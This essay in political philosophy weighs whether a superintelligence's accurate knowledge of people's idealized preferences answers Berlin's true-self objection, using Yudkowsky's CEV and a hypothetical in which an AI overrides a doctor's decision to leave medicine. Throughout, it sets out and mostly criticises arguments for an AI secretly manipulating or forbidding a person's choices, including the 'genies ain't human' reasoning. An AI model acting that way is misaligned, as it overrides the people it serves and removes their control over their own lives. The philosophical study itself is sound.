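# Whether a superintelligence's accurate knowledge of people's idealized preferences answers the true-self objection

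## The objection, and the reply that a superintelligence would know

The true-self objection is an argument in political philosophy against rulers who claim to know what people really want. Isaiah Berlin made it in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), his inaugural lecture at Oxford. He had in mind human rulers, above all the totalitarian governments of his century, which overrode what their subjects asked for and called this freedom. The objection may also apply to a proposal that some writers on artificial intelligence have made since 2004, that a superintelligence (a machine that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking) should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Defenders of the proposal reply that the machine would be right about what people want, which no dictator could honestly claim. How far this reply answers the objection depends on what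 is wrong with ruling in the name of a true self.

### Negative and positive liberty

Berlin separated two questions about liberty that people tend to confuse. The first is how large an area a person has in which to act without interference from others, which is the extent of their negative liberty. The second is who or what controls the person's choices, and people have positive liberty to the extent that they control those choices themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a driver who turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. Nobody blocks any of the roads, so nobody restricts her negative liberty in making these turns. But she is making them because she craves a cigarette and the tobacco shop is about to close, and the detour will probably make her miss the train to an appointment she cares about. She would like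 to be rid of the craving. She lacks positive liberty because she is not in control of where she goes.

Positive liberty begins with the ordinary wish to be one's own master. The trouble comes from dividing a person into two selves, one of which masters the other. Part of the driver wants to keep the appointment and part of her wants to smoke. It seems natural to rank the first part higher, as the more rational, and then to treat it as her true self, distinct from her actual self (Berlin's word was "empirical"), which has the wishes she has now. It is then easy to think that some people reason better than others and can therefore see what the driver's true self wants when she cannot. If they force her past the tobacco shop, they can say that they are carrying out her own will and making her free. Berlin described a still larger step, in which the true self becomes a nation, a church or a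 class, and a government speaks for it.

The objection is that acting on a person's supposed true self licenses others to override the actual person and call the result that person's freedom.

Berlin also described the positive view in a 1962 television interview, reproduced on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page. He said that someone who holds this view need not mind how far control reaches into his life, provided that the people who govern him are sympathetic to him or understand his interests. A superintelligence with an accurate model of every citizen would understand their interests better than any party or church has.

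### Idealized preferences and Yudkowsky's proposal

Idealized preferences are what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. People often act on one another's idealized preferences. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator when there is only lemonade. Most people would bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would ask for it if he knew what was there.

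The example that matters most for AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision, and he uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. He gives several reasons why handing over box A doesn't help Fred. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will wish he had taken the other box. He wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the simple fact of where the diamond was.

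The Fred who asks for box B differs very little from the real Fred, but other idealizations change a person much more. Arbital lists three directions they can take: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. In a darker case of Yudkowsky's, which draws on self-knowledge, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and made up the reason he gives, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he had less hatred in him, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Few readers will object to that result, but the procedure has now set aside a decision that Fred would defend if asked, which it did not have to do in the case of the boxes.

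To work out a person's extrapolated volition, an AI needs a defined procedure that takes a model of the person's mind and computes what that mind would want after the improvements. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act where the extrapolated volitions of humankind agree. He describes these volitions as what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further in one another's company. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the demand for agreement. Nearly everyone, however much they learned, would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips, so the system should prevent that. People might never agree on pizza toppings, so the system should not interfere with that choice. Agreement is not decided by majority vote, since Yudkowsky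 would let a strong, settled preference in 10% of humanity outweigh a weak, confused one in 60%.

Arbital argues against having the machine do what people say, because people would hurt themselves with ill-considered wishes. It varies the refrigerator example so that someone asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice is poisonous. That case is hard to dispute. Arbital also presents CEV as a goal for a later system, not the first superintelligence, and says developers should attempt it only if they are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with something so complicated.

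CEV invites the true-self objection because its purpose is to address the gap between what people decide and what they would want. Yudkowsky writes that direct voting is a bad idea because people's decisions do not match their volitions. The extrapolation gives some weight to a person's present decision, but may override it if their future self would predictably recoil from it. Yudkowsky expects people to take over by direct vote once they are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. This is close to the arrangement Berlin described, with an actual self who votes, a wiser self whose wishes prevail, and a power that can tell them apart and decides when the voter has matured. Yudkowsky counts it as a philosophical advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to an outside god, since the volition in charge is humanity's own. A reader of Berlin will find this less reassuring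 than Yudkowsky intends, because the rulers in Berlin's account also claimed that the ruling will was really people's own.

The paper includes an exchange with a correspondent, Christian Rovner, who worried that CEV could coerce particular individuals. Yudkowsky did not deny it, and replied that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion. He kept the design because a procedure that begins with humanity as a whole can later transfer choices to individuals, but one that begins with separate individuals could not do the reverse. The safeguard he offered was a "Last Judge", a person who would inspect the predicted outcome and could switch the system off before it took effect.

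### Ana's decision

A smaller case makes the issue easier to see. Ana is a doctor who has decided to leave medicine and compose music. A superintelligence with a complete and accurate model of her mind knows that Ana, fully informed and with time to reflect, would stay. Suppose that nobody else has much at stake, so that the only good in question is her own. The superintelligence could do one of three things:

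- tell Ana what it knows and leave the decision to her;
- quietly arrange matters so that she stays, with a well-timed promotion, say, or a lost application to the conservatory;
- forbid her to leave.

This is much simpler than CEV, which pools the wishes of all humankind. Yudkowsky also hoped CEV would settle on a few background rules instead of managing individual lives. But the true-self objection concerns what a ruler may do to a person, so one person is enough to test it.

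In Fred's case, the counterpart to Ana's, Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do: advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside, hand him box B, burn box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly so that he learns to be careful. With a diamond at stake, the choice among most of these hardly seems to matter. Fred wants one thing, he would name it himself, and he gets it. A secret transfer even lets him have the box he asked for. Ana's decision is harder to describe this way, because leaving medicine to compose is at least partly a decision about what to care for. A defender of the superintelligence may say that she too wants a diamond, the life that suits her best, and has guessed the wrong box. But it is not obvious that she was looking for something already settled, which she could find or miss.

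If the superintelligence tells Ana what it knows, the accuracy of that knowledge provides most of the justification for telling her. She receives true and relevant information about herself. She can ask how the machine reached its conclusion and weigh the answer, and she can still leave. But a system that can predict her every response could also pick words that are certain to move her, and telling her would then become closer to arranging her decision. Arbital guards against something similar by admitting new arguments into the extrapolation only if they are not "hacking" the brain that considers them. Suppose, then, that the superintelligence tells her honestly and fully, without choosing its words for their effect.

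Accuracy does not justify the other two courses so easily. The fact that Ana would want to stay if she were fully informed may show that staying is better for her by her own standards, but it does not yet show that anyone may keep her there without asking, or after she has refused. Both courses are forms of paternalism, which means interfering with a person for their own good, either against their will or without asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses a narrower definition that requires the interference to go against the person's will. Forbidding Ana to leave clearly fits that definition. Secret arrangement fits it less well, because she never meets an obstacle that she could recognize as one. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a broader definition that covers secret arrangement. It counts an act as paternalistic if it limits someone's liberty or interferes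 with their decision-making for their own good, and does so against their will, without their consent, or contrary to or regardless of their values and preferences. The lost application interferes with Ana's decision, and nobody has asked her about it.

*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe 2023) also draws a distinction that favors the superintelligence. An external paternalist judges people's choices by a standard from outside their own point of view, as a government does when it decides that a life in medicine is worthier than one in music. An internal paternalist judges them by a standard within that point of view, which may include their "true" or "ideal" self. The superintelligence is an internal paternalist because it holds Ana to what she herself would conclude. She therefore cannot complain that it has imposed somebody else's values on her, though she can still complain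 that it interfered.

### The reply from accuracy

The defense of the superintelligence can now take the form of a short argument, the reply from accuracy:

1. Ruling people in the name of their true selves is wrong because rulers are mistaken or self-serving about what those selves want.
2. This superintelligence is neither mistaken nor self-serving about it.
3. So it is not wrong for this superintelligence to rule people in the name of their true selves.

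For the conclusion to follow, "because" in premise 1 has to mean "only because". If there were other reasons, they would still apply to a ruler free of error and self-interest. The dispute is therefore mainly over premise 1, and over which of four grounds the objection rests on. The first, fallibility, is that human rulers err about other people or abuse the claim to know them. The second is that there is no single fact about what a person would want, since different ways of improving the conditions may lead the same person to different conclusions. The third is that what someone would choose is not what they have chosen, so even a perfect forecast of Ana's consent is not her consent. The fourth, respect, is that a person has a right to direct their own life, even if someone else knows best.

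Premise 1 states only the fallibility ground, but critics of paternalism have long had other grounds too. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes the practical argument that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from an appeal to a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates whatever its results. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two similar arguments in John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English defender of liberty. One is utilitarian, based on consequences, and the other is based on the absolute value of free choice. Dworkin thinks the utilitarian argument can support only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban. A critic of a bungling or corrupt government can use both arguments without saying which one the objection depends on. But if a ruler reliably makes people better off by their own standards, the argument from harm loses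 most of its force, and the critic has to say whether the objection had any other basis.

We can grant the superintelligence its knowledge for the sake of argument, since a doubt about whether such a machine could exist would leave premise 1 untouched. But knowing what Ana would want is different from having a motive to act on it. A machine could model her perfectly and be indifferent to her, or use the model to sell her things. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that present-day systems learn early in training what people mean by words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness", and that it is possible to understand these concepts without being motivated by them. Premise 2 therefore contains two assumptions, that the superintelligence is not mistaken and that it is not self-serving. Accurate knowledge supports only the first, so the designers would have to secure the second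 in some other way. We can suppose that they have, and that the superintelligence wants nothing except Ana's good as she would see it.

A superintelligence that knows Ana's idealized preferences may still lack the right to act on them. Her sister might know her better than she knows herself, and love her, and still have no business calling the conservatory to withdraw her application. Yudkowsky himself separates knowledge from authority when he writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. On this view, Ana may go on believing that she ought to compose, and the superintelligence need not argue with her. But it could respect her opinion and still deliberately lose her application, and she and the machine's defenders disagree about whether it may do that.

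## What Berlin's objection rests on

The reply from accuracy treats the true-self objection as a complaint about rulers who misjudge or exploit the people they rule. Berlin did make that complaint in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, but he also made three others. He argued that a ruler who acts on what people would choose has no right to say that they have chosen it, that paternalism insults people who mean to run their own lives, and that human aims conflict, so no plan could satisfy them all. He ran these complaints together, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

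### Impersonation

Berlin granted a good deal to paternalists. He thought it possible, and at times justifiable, to coerce people for the sake of a goal such as public health, which they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. His complaint is about what the ruler may go on to say. Someone who keeps Ana in medicine for her own good might make any of these claims:

1. I know better than Ana what is good for her.
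2. If Ana were as rational and well informed as I am, she would not resist me.
3. Ana's true self has already chosen to stay, so I am not coercing her.

A ruler can be right about claims 1 and 2. Berlin called claim 3 a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

Even if the superintelligence is right about claims 1 and 2, that doesn't support claim 3. The actual Ana has decided to leave, and learning more about what she would decide in other circumstances doesn't change that. Premise 1 of the reply from accuracy covers only error and self-interest, so it leaves out Berlin's central charge, which applies even to a ruler who knows best.

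The charge is also limited. An honest superintelligence could give up claim 3 and tell Ana that it is coercing her, that she will lose some freedom, and that she will be better off. Berlin allowed that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, and may even enlarge their liberty. So the argument about impersonation shows that forcing someone is still coercion, whatever they would have agreed to, but not that coercion is always wrong.

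Admitting the coercion still makes a practical difference. When Berlin discussed giving up some liberty for equality, he insisted that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". A ruler who believes that Ana has lost nothing has no reason to ask whether her gain is worth the loss, but one who admits that she is losing something has to ask, and may conclude that it isn't.

Yudkowsky can avoid claim 3 because he distinguishes a person's decision from their volition and did not deny that CEV might coerce people. A defender of CEV would commit the impersonation by arguing that the system cannot coerce anyone because it acts on humanity's own volition.

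### Error and abuse

Claim 3 is dangerous partly because a ruler can adapt it to almost any purpose. Whoever decides what a person's true self is can also decide what would make that person free. Berlin wrote that with enough manipulation of the definition of man, "freedom can be made to mean whatever the manipulator wishes".

The definition of the true self can expand from one person to a whole nation or class. It can also shift from the reasoning part of a person to the more rational people in a society. If my reason may rightly suppress my passions, it can seem to follow that educated people may rightly suppress uneducated ones. Berlin called this transition fatal and almost imperceptible.

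Berlin's main example is Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher who began as an individualist and later defended a tightly organized state. In Berlin's paraphrase, the sage "knows you better than you know yourself", because you are the victim of your passions and cannot understand your true goals. Fichte compared ruling to teaching. A teacher makes children do things they will see the reasons for only later, and does not consult them because they cannot yet judge.

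Accuracy helps the superintelligence most against this complaint, which is Berlin's version of the fallibility ground. He described a legislator who wants to pass only laws that every rational citizen would approve, but who can identify them only by consulting his own reason. When citizens object, he concludes that they must be irrational, so no objection could show him that he was wrong. The superintelligence is in a better position because it consults a model of Ana and may get an answer it would not have guessed from its own values. It would presumably find that some doctors who want to compose really should leave medicine, and it would then have no reason to stop them. It also does not need to replace Ana with a nation or a class, since it can model her individually.

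Fichte's promise that people will later see the reasons for their treatment is harder to assess. The superintelligence might truthfully tell Ana that in ten years she will be glad she stayed. But ten more years in medicine would change her, and that change might be what makes her glad. Berlin noted that few governments have had trouble making their subjects want what the government wanted, and that slaves who sincerely call themselves free are still slaves. What Ana would want now if fully informed is better evidence than her later gladness because it does not depend on how staying would change her.

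The superintelligence accurately knows what Ana would want under certain improved conditions, but someone still has to decide which conditions count as improvements. If different reasonable choices would lead to different answers about what she would want, whoever chooses has some of the power that worried Berlin.

Berlin also took a warning from Benjamin Constant, a French liberal who had the dictatorship of the French Revolution in mind. Constant thought that people usually blame oppression on particular rulers when the real cause is how much power the rulers hold. Transferring unlimited authority to different rulers would not help, in his view, because some powers are too great for any human to hold. A superintelligence that can decide who may change careers also has a great deal of power. Its defenders may reply that it is not human, but Ana's safety would still depend entirely on its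 continuing to aim at her good.

### Standing

Late in the lecture, Berlin turned to people who say they lack freedom when they actually lack recognition, because others ignore them, patronize them, or treat them as units in a statistic. He used this to explain why paternalism is despotic. It is "an insult to my conception of myself as a human being", someone who is determined to live by his own purposes, which are "not necessarily rational or benevolent", and is entitled to have others recognize this. Paternalism can be despotic in this way without being more oppressive than brutal tyranny.

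The superintelligence objects to Ana's decision because she would abandon it after full information and reflection. If Berlin is right, the superintelligence may be right about that and still not be excused for overriding her. On his view, she is entitled to recognition because the purpose is hers, and it can be hers even if it is badly founded.

Earlier in the lecture, Berlin gave a more traditional argument, drawn from Immanuel Kant. On this argument, people create their own values, so steering them toward goals that only the reformer can see treats them as objects without wills. Lying to them does the same, even for their benefit. This seems to condemn the lost conservatory application. But as Berlin states the argument, the reformer's fault is that he uses people for his ends and not for theirs. The superintelligence is an internal paternalist, so it can answer that the end it serves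 is Ana's own. That answer is harder to give to the charge of insult, because someone can serve Ana's ends faithfully and still insult her by refusing to treat the decision as hers.

Berlin also thought recognition could come only from members of the society to which a person feels she belongs. He used this to explain why someone in a newly independent country might complain less about rude treatment by his own people than about a just, gentle and well-meaning administrator from outside. The superintelligence resembles the administrator because it is competent and kind but does not belong to Ana's society. On Berlin's view, it could know everything about her and still be unable to give her the recognition she wants.

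The example of the administrator counts against the opposite conclusion, that a machine which cannot recognize Ana cannot insult her any more than bad weather can. Someone might draw that conclusion from Rousseau's remark, which Berlin quoted, that the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does. But people resented the administrator even though he bore them no ill will and his recognition would not have satisfied them. Ana could also direct her complaint at the people who put the machine in charge of her career, and they do belong to her society.

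An appeal to standing can explain why the superintelligence wrongs Ana, but not why it makes her less free. In this part of the lecture, Berlin said that what people seek when they seek recognition is "akin to, but not itself, freedom", and that it has more to do with solidarity and mutual understanding. He thought that confusing recognition with freedom helped dictators, because people who feel that a ruler is one of their own may say he has liberated them.

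Much of what Berlin wrote here is also about how people feel, and Ana will not feel insulted if the machine quietly loses her application. The complaint covers her only because Berlin said that people are entitled to recognition, and Ana is entitled to it whether or not she finds out about the loss. He asserted this entitlement more than he argued for it. His claim is an early version of the respect ground, and later philosophers have tried to say more exactly what the insult is.

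### Plural ends

In the last part of the lecture, Berlin blamed one belief above all others for the killing of individuals in the name of great ideals. This was the belief that there is a final solution, in which everything people value turns out to be compatible. Berlin thought that no "single formula" could bring all human aims into harmony. Justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to one's country with loyalty to one's friends. People have to choose between equally ultimate aims, and whichever they choose, they lose something.

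Ana wants to heal people and to write music, and she may value each for its own sake. The superintelligence can tell her how many patients she would treat and how good her music would be, but she still has to decide which of these ends to give up. Berlin objected to treating such decisions as "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". At the start of the lecture, he had said that if people agreed about ends, the only questions left would be about means, and "experts or machines" could settle those.

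Berlin argued that nobody has a guarantee in advance that all true values fit together, and that ordinary experience gives us no reason to expect them to. These are good reasons to doubt that a single formula could reconcile them, but they do not show that the belief in one is "demonstrably false", as he claimed. He also wrote that clear-cut and certain answers are impossible in principle, even in a world of wholly good and rational people with wholly clear ideas. If that is true, a ruler with more accurate knowledge would not find them either.

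The superintelligence only has to predict whether Ana would pick a life in medicine or music after full reflection, which a friend might do without measuring the two on one scale. Berlin's argument doesn't rule out such a prediction, but it does weaken the authority of the predicted choice. If the two lives are equally ultimate, a fully informed Ana who picks medicine has made a different choice between the same two goods, and the actual Ana has not missed a correct answer.

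The exception is a mistake of fact. Suppose Ana is leaving because she believes the conservatory will teach her to write operas, but it has closed its opera department. Then the superintelligence knows something that is relevant to her decision by her own standards. Its accuracy matters more when her decision rests on beliefs about the world than when she is settling what to care about. Berlin did not discuss the separate question of whether a fully informed Ana would arrive at only one choice.

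This complaint applies less to CEV than to the systems Berlin attacked, because CEV acts only where people's extrapolated volitions agree and so doesn't need a formula for reconciling every aim. But Berlin thought ultimate aims conflict within a single life as well as between people, so even extrapolating one person's volition would require dealing with such conflicts.

### What Berlin conceded

Twice in the lecture, Berlin described what would follow if his opponents were right, and defenders of the superintelligence can quote both passages. One is in his discussion of the rationalists, by whom he meant thinkers who held that a rational law takes no freedom away from a rational person. He said that if social problems could be solved the way natural science solves its problems, and if reason were what these thinkers said it was, then "all this would perhaps follow", and liberty would coincide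 with law.

In the other passage, Berlin supposes that people are certain their aims would never conflict in some achievable future. They would no longer face the agony of choosing, he writes, and the freedom to choose would lose its "central importance". Any method of bringing that future nearer would then seem fully justified, however much freedom people had to give up.

A defender may say that the superintelligence finally provides what the rationalists only claimed to have. It provides some of it. Berlin listed the assumptions behind their view:

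- all people have one true purpose, which is rational self-direction;
- the aims of all rational beings fit into one harmonious pattern, which some people may see more clearly than others;
- conflict arises only because people are not rational enough;
- once everyone is rational, they will obey the laws of their own natures and so be both law-abiding and free.

A superintelligence's accuracy does not make it any more likely that human aims fit together in a single pattern. If such a pattern existed, the superintelligence would see it more clearly than anyone, but if human aims conflict, an accurate model of them will show the conflict.

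The concession about law is also narrower than it appears. Berlin's example is a law that forbids what no sane person could conceivably wish to do, but Ana is sane and wishes to leave. And he was describing a society whose members have all become rational, so they hardly notice the rules, which gradually wither away. A superintelligence that forbids Ana to leave is ruling someone who has not become the person in its model, since that person would stay without a prohibition.

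A passage near the start of the lecture, however, supports an objection that does not depend on any mistake about what Ana would want. Berlin wrote that to block "every door but one" in front of a man is to sin against the truth that he has a life of his own to live, no matter how noble the prospect behind the open door or how benevolent the people who arranged it. Ana's case fits this description closely, since medicine is a noble prospect and the superintelligence is benevolent, but it has closed off the conservatory.

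But this may not be Berlin's final view. He wrote it while explaining what made liberty sacred to Mill, and he described the conception of man behind it as "much disputed". Elsewhere he denied that individual freedom is the only standard for social action, or even the dominant one. He pointed out that societies compel children to go to school and justify this by saying that ignorance is worse than the restraint. He would probably have considered closing the door a serious wrong that something else could outweigh.

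The concessions and the passage about doors are easier to reconcile than they look. Berlin thought freedom is valuable as an end in itself because people must choose between conflicting aims. He contrasted this with the view that people need freedom only while their ideas are confused and their lives disordered, and that a cure might one day end the need. A superintelligence could cure the confusion, but on his account freedom would keep its value as long as people's aims still conflicted, as Ana's do. He left it less clear whether closing doors would still wrong people in a world without such conflict. The passage about "central importance" suggests that closing doors would matter much less there, but the passage about insult gives a reason to object that doesn't depend on conflict.

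### Critics of the lecture

Many philosophers think Berlin was unfair to positive liberty. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?*, published in *Critical Review*, examines three of his worries. The tyranny worry is that rulers can oppress people in the name of their real selves. The moralization worry is that freedom turns into doing what one ought to do. The inner-citadel worry is that people could become freer just by giving up the desires that others frustrate, as a slave might by learning not to want to leave. The article concludes that these may be reasonable worries about any concept of liberty but are not compelling criticisms of positive liberty in particular.

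Berlin had conceded part of this. He wrote that one can perform the same sleight of hand "just as easily" with negative liberty, by saying that the self with which nobody may interfere is the real man within and not the individual with his everyday wishes. But he claimed that the idea of self-mastery had in fact been used this way more often, because it already suggests a person divided into a controller and something to control. In a later introduction, Berlin called positive liberty "a valid universal goal" and said that his main concern had been to show that the two liberties are not the same thing. Quentin Skinner credits him with showing this in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books.

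The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gerald MacCallum's argument that there is only one concept of freedom, on which an agent is free from some constraint to do or become something. On his view, people who seem to disagree about freedom disagree about what to count as the agent, the constraint and the goal. But the complaint about impersonation can still be made in these terms. The agent was Ana, with all her present beliefs and desires, and the ruler has replaced her with a more rational agent who wants something else. So if the critics are right that the worries apply to every concept of liberty, the superintelligence's defenders would face the true-self objection whichever concept they used.

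John Christman's defense of positive liberty is more useful to them, though it also shows how much such defenses have relied on rulers' ignorance. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) makes freedom depend on how a person came to have her desires. She must have been in a position to reflect on how a desire developed, and she must either not have resisted that development or be someone who would not have resisted it had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that clouds reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress. Her beliefs and desires must also not be plainly inconsistent.

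Christman answers the worry about tyranny by arguing that a ruler could override someone for being inconsistent only by knowing the inner structure of her beliefs and desires better than she does, which he calls a practical impossibility. A superintelligence with a complete model of Ana's mind would have that knowledge. Christman also considers a stricter account of freedom, which requires a person's beliefs to fit the evidence. Under that account, a better-informed person could interfere with her without reducing her freedom. This does not trouble Christman because he expects few such cases, such as when someone is about to step onto a faulty bridge. But a superintelligence would be better informed than Ana about almost everything, so there would be many such cases.

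Christman's other arguments do not depend on the ruler's ignorance. He denies that a person needs correct values to be free, and compares two people who commit similar wrongs, one deliberately and the other under a hypnotist's commands. Their acts are equally bad, but the first person has something of great value that the second lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, because Christman ties freedom to how desires form and not to their content, forcing someone to do one thing instead of another can never make her more free. If Ana's desire to compose formed in the right way, she is free in wanting it, even if better information would have changed her mind. If she stays because of a promotion the machine arranged, and would have resisted had she known, her new wish to stay is not free.

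Charles Taylor attacked the negative view in a 1979 essay now online as *What's wrong with negative liberty* (2012). He held that freedom involves actually directing one's life, and that fear or false standards can prevent this just as external obstacles can. He argued that a person can be wrong about which of her desires stand in her way, so she is not the final authority on whether she is free. Askland's *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom* quotes him asking how she could never be wrong "unless there is nothing to be right or wrong about".

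This helps the superintelligence, because if Ana can be wrong about what she really wants, the machine can be right about it. But it does not follow that the machine may act on what it knows. Taylor's examples are also desires that a person could lose and still be who she is. That may be true of the driver's craving for a cigarette, but it is probably not true of Ana's wish to compose.

Askland objects that Taylor merges political freedom with personal freedom. On Taylor's approach, we could not say whether citizens are free to vote without endlessly studying how they might be deceiving themselves. If we keep the two apart, Ana may be confused about what she wants and still have the same political freedom to leave her job as anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position among liberals who take people's choices at face value out of respect for them. These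 liberals may deliberately ignore what goes on inside a person. A superintelligence that knew everything that goes on inside Ana would give them no reason to change their minds, because they never denied that people have inner lives.

Accuracy therefore answers some of Berlin's complaints better than others.

| Strand | The complaint | Does accuracy bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The ruler treats what Ana would choose as what she has chosen. | No. A correct prediction of her choice is still not her choice. The complaint does not rule out coercion that the ruler admits to. |
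| Error and abuse | Rulers misjudge people's true selves, or define them to suit their own purposes. | Largely. Accuracy removes mistakes about what Ana would want, but not the power to define the improved conditions or the need for a good motive. |
| Standing | The ruler insults Ana by not treating her purposes as hers to pursue, even if they are irrational. | No. Knowing her purposes is different from recognizing her right to act on them. |
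| Plural ends | Ultimate aims conflict, and no formula gives the correct choice between them. | In part. Accuracy corrects Ana's mistakes of fact and may predict her choice, but it does not make one ultimate aim the right one. |

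## If the trouble is human error: what accurate knowledge removes

Suppose premise 1 of the reply from accuracy is true, and ruling people in the name of their true selves is wrong only because rulers misjudge those selves or twist them to suit their own purposes. This view relies on the fallibility ground alone. People who hold it need only claim that people usually judge their own lives better than others do, even if they don't always judge them well.

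### Mill on who knows best

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this view in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). It covers adults of ordinary understanding and conduct that need not affect anyone else. Ana's decision fits, since nobody else has much at stake in it. Mill still let others give a person reasons, urge him to be stronger, and press unasked-for advice on him, as long as he remained the final judge.

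Mill's reasons are mostly about what people care about and what they know. A person cares more about how his own life goes than anyone else does, except perhaps those closest to him, and society has only a slight and indirect interest in it. Mill also wrote that the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" those of anyone else. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions, such as that doctors who give up a secure career come to regret it. That presumption may be false, and even if it is true of most doctors, Ana may be an exception, and the people who apply it to her see her only from outside.

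Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that, when the public does interfere, the odds are that it "interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". The majority will be right more often than not about laws against harming others, because there it is judging its own interests. But its opinion on how somebody else should live is at best some people's view of what is good for other people, and is as likely to be wrong as right. Often the majority doesn't consider the other person's good at all, only its own taste. The Puritans, for example, tried to put down nearly all amusements, especially music, wherever they had enough power.

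Mill also imagined a country whose Muslim majority bans everyone from eating pork because it finds the practice revolting and sincerely believes that God forbids it. He expected his English readers to object, but pointed out that they could not do so consistently if they wanted to enforce their own religious feelings at home. If they did both, they would be adopting the "logic of persecutors", who think they may persecute others because they are right, and that others may not persecute them because the others are wrong.

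The fallibility ground is that outsiders make mistakes, that their mistakes lean toward what they already prefer, and that they feel just as certain when they are wrong. A rule that let people interfere whenever they were sure would therefore permit some of the worst interference. This is why Mill could admit that people make mistakes by ignoring good advice and still hold that these mistakes do less harm than letting others force them to do what those others think is good for them.

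Most of this does not apply to the superintelligence. Mill assumes that Ana knows her own mind better than outsiders do, but a superintelligence with a complete model of her mind would know it better than she does. It does not need to rely on presumptions about doctors in general, because it can tell whether Ana is the exception. The record Mill cites concerns human majorities, so it is poor evidence about a machine that does not judge by its own tastes.

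Mill described a ruler a little like this one. He wrote that it is easy to imagine an ideal public that leaves people alone in all uncertain matters and forbids only what universal experience has condemned, but he asked where anyone had ever seen such a public. Defenders of the superintelligence may say they are offering to build one, but Mill's ideal public would have let Ana leave medicine for music, since universal experience does not condemn that. The superintelligence claims to know something about Ana in particular, and Mill did not expect anyone but Ana to have that kind of knowledge.

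Two of Mill's points still hold even if the superintelligence's knowledge is accurate. First, Ana's interest in her own life is a matter of motive, and the superintelligence shares it only because we have supposed that it does. Second, Mill thought that people of vigorous and independent character rebel against control of their personal concerns, and may make a show of doing the opposite of what they are told. If the superintelligence forbids Ana to leave, she may give less to her patients and come to resent medicine. But it could forecast her resentment and weigh it against the benefits of interfering. That would give it a reason to interfere less often or more quietly, but not to leave her alone. Mill also valued individuality in its own right, but that argument does not depend on who knows best.

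### "Genies ain't human"

Yudkowsky accepts much the same reasons for caution but treats them as reasons that apply to humans. He sees an obvious moral hazard in "volitionism", the practice of helping people according to their volitions instead of their decisions. In everyday life, he writes, someone helping a friend, Fred, should stop extrapolating once Fred would no longer readily accept the result. People are not reliable enough at extrapolating, and evolution has made them too eager to interfere with others "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allows some exceptions, such as parents with their children.

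He measures how far an extrapolation has gone by its distance from the person's actual decision:

- at short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion;
- at medium distance, the person would need a long education and a good deal of argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious;
- at long distance, the person as they are now would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

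Humans can usually go only a short distance and still claim to be acting on someone's behalf.

Yudkowsky then imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred orders it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he concludes. "Different precautions apply." His reply from accuracy is that the rule against overriding Fred rested on two human failings, so it does not bind a genie that has neither.

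The example does not fully support the conclusion, because Fred's case differs from Ana's in two ways. Fred's wish is deadly, and he needs the genie to carry it out, so the genie can protect him simply by refusing. Ana's wish is not deadly, and she can resign and apply to the conservatory without the superintelligence's help, so it can stop her only by interfering. Someone could consistently believe that a genie should refuse deadly wishes and that it should not prevent people from changing careers.

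The measure of distance also clarifies when interference would matter. If Ana's idealized preference for staying lies at a short distance, the superintelligence can tell her what it knows and she will agree, so there will be nothing to arrange or forbid. When a bridge is about to collapse, there may be no time to explain, but Ana has time. Forbidding her to leave changes the outcome only if she would still leave after hearing the explanation, which puts the preference at medium distance or beyond. Accuracy therefore has to justify overriding someone who has heard the case and rejected it, which a friend may not do under the rule for humans.

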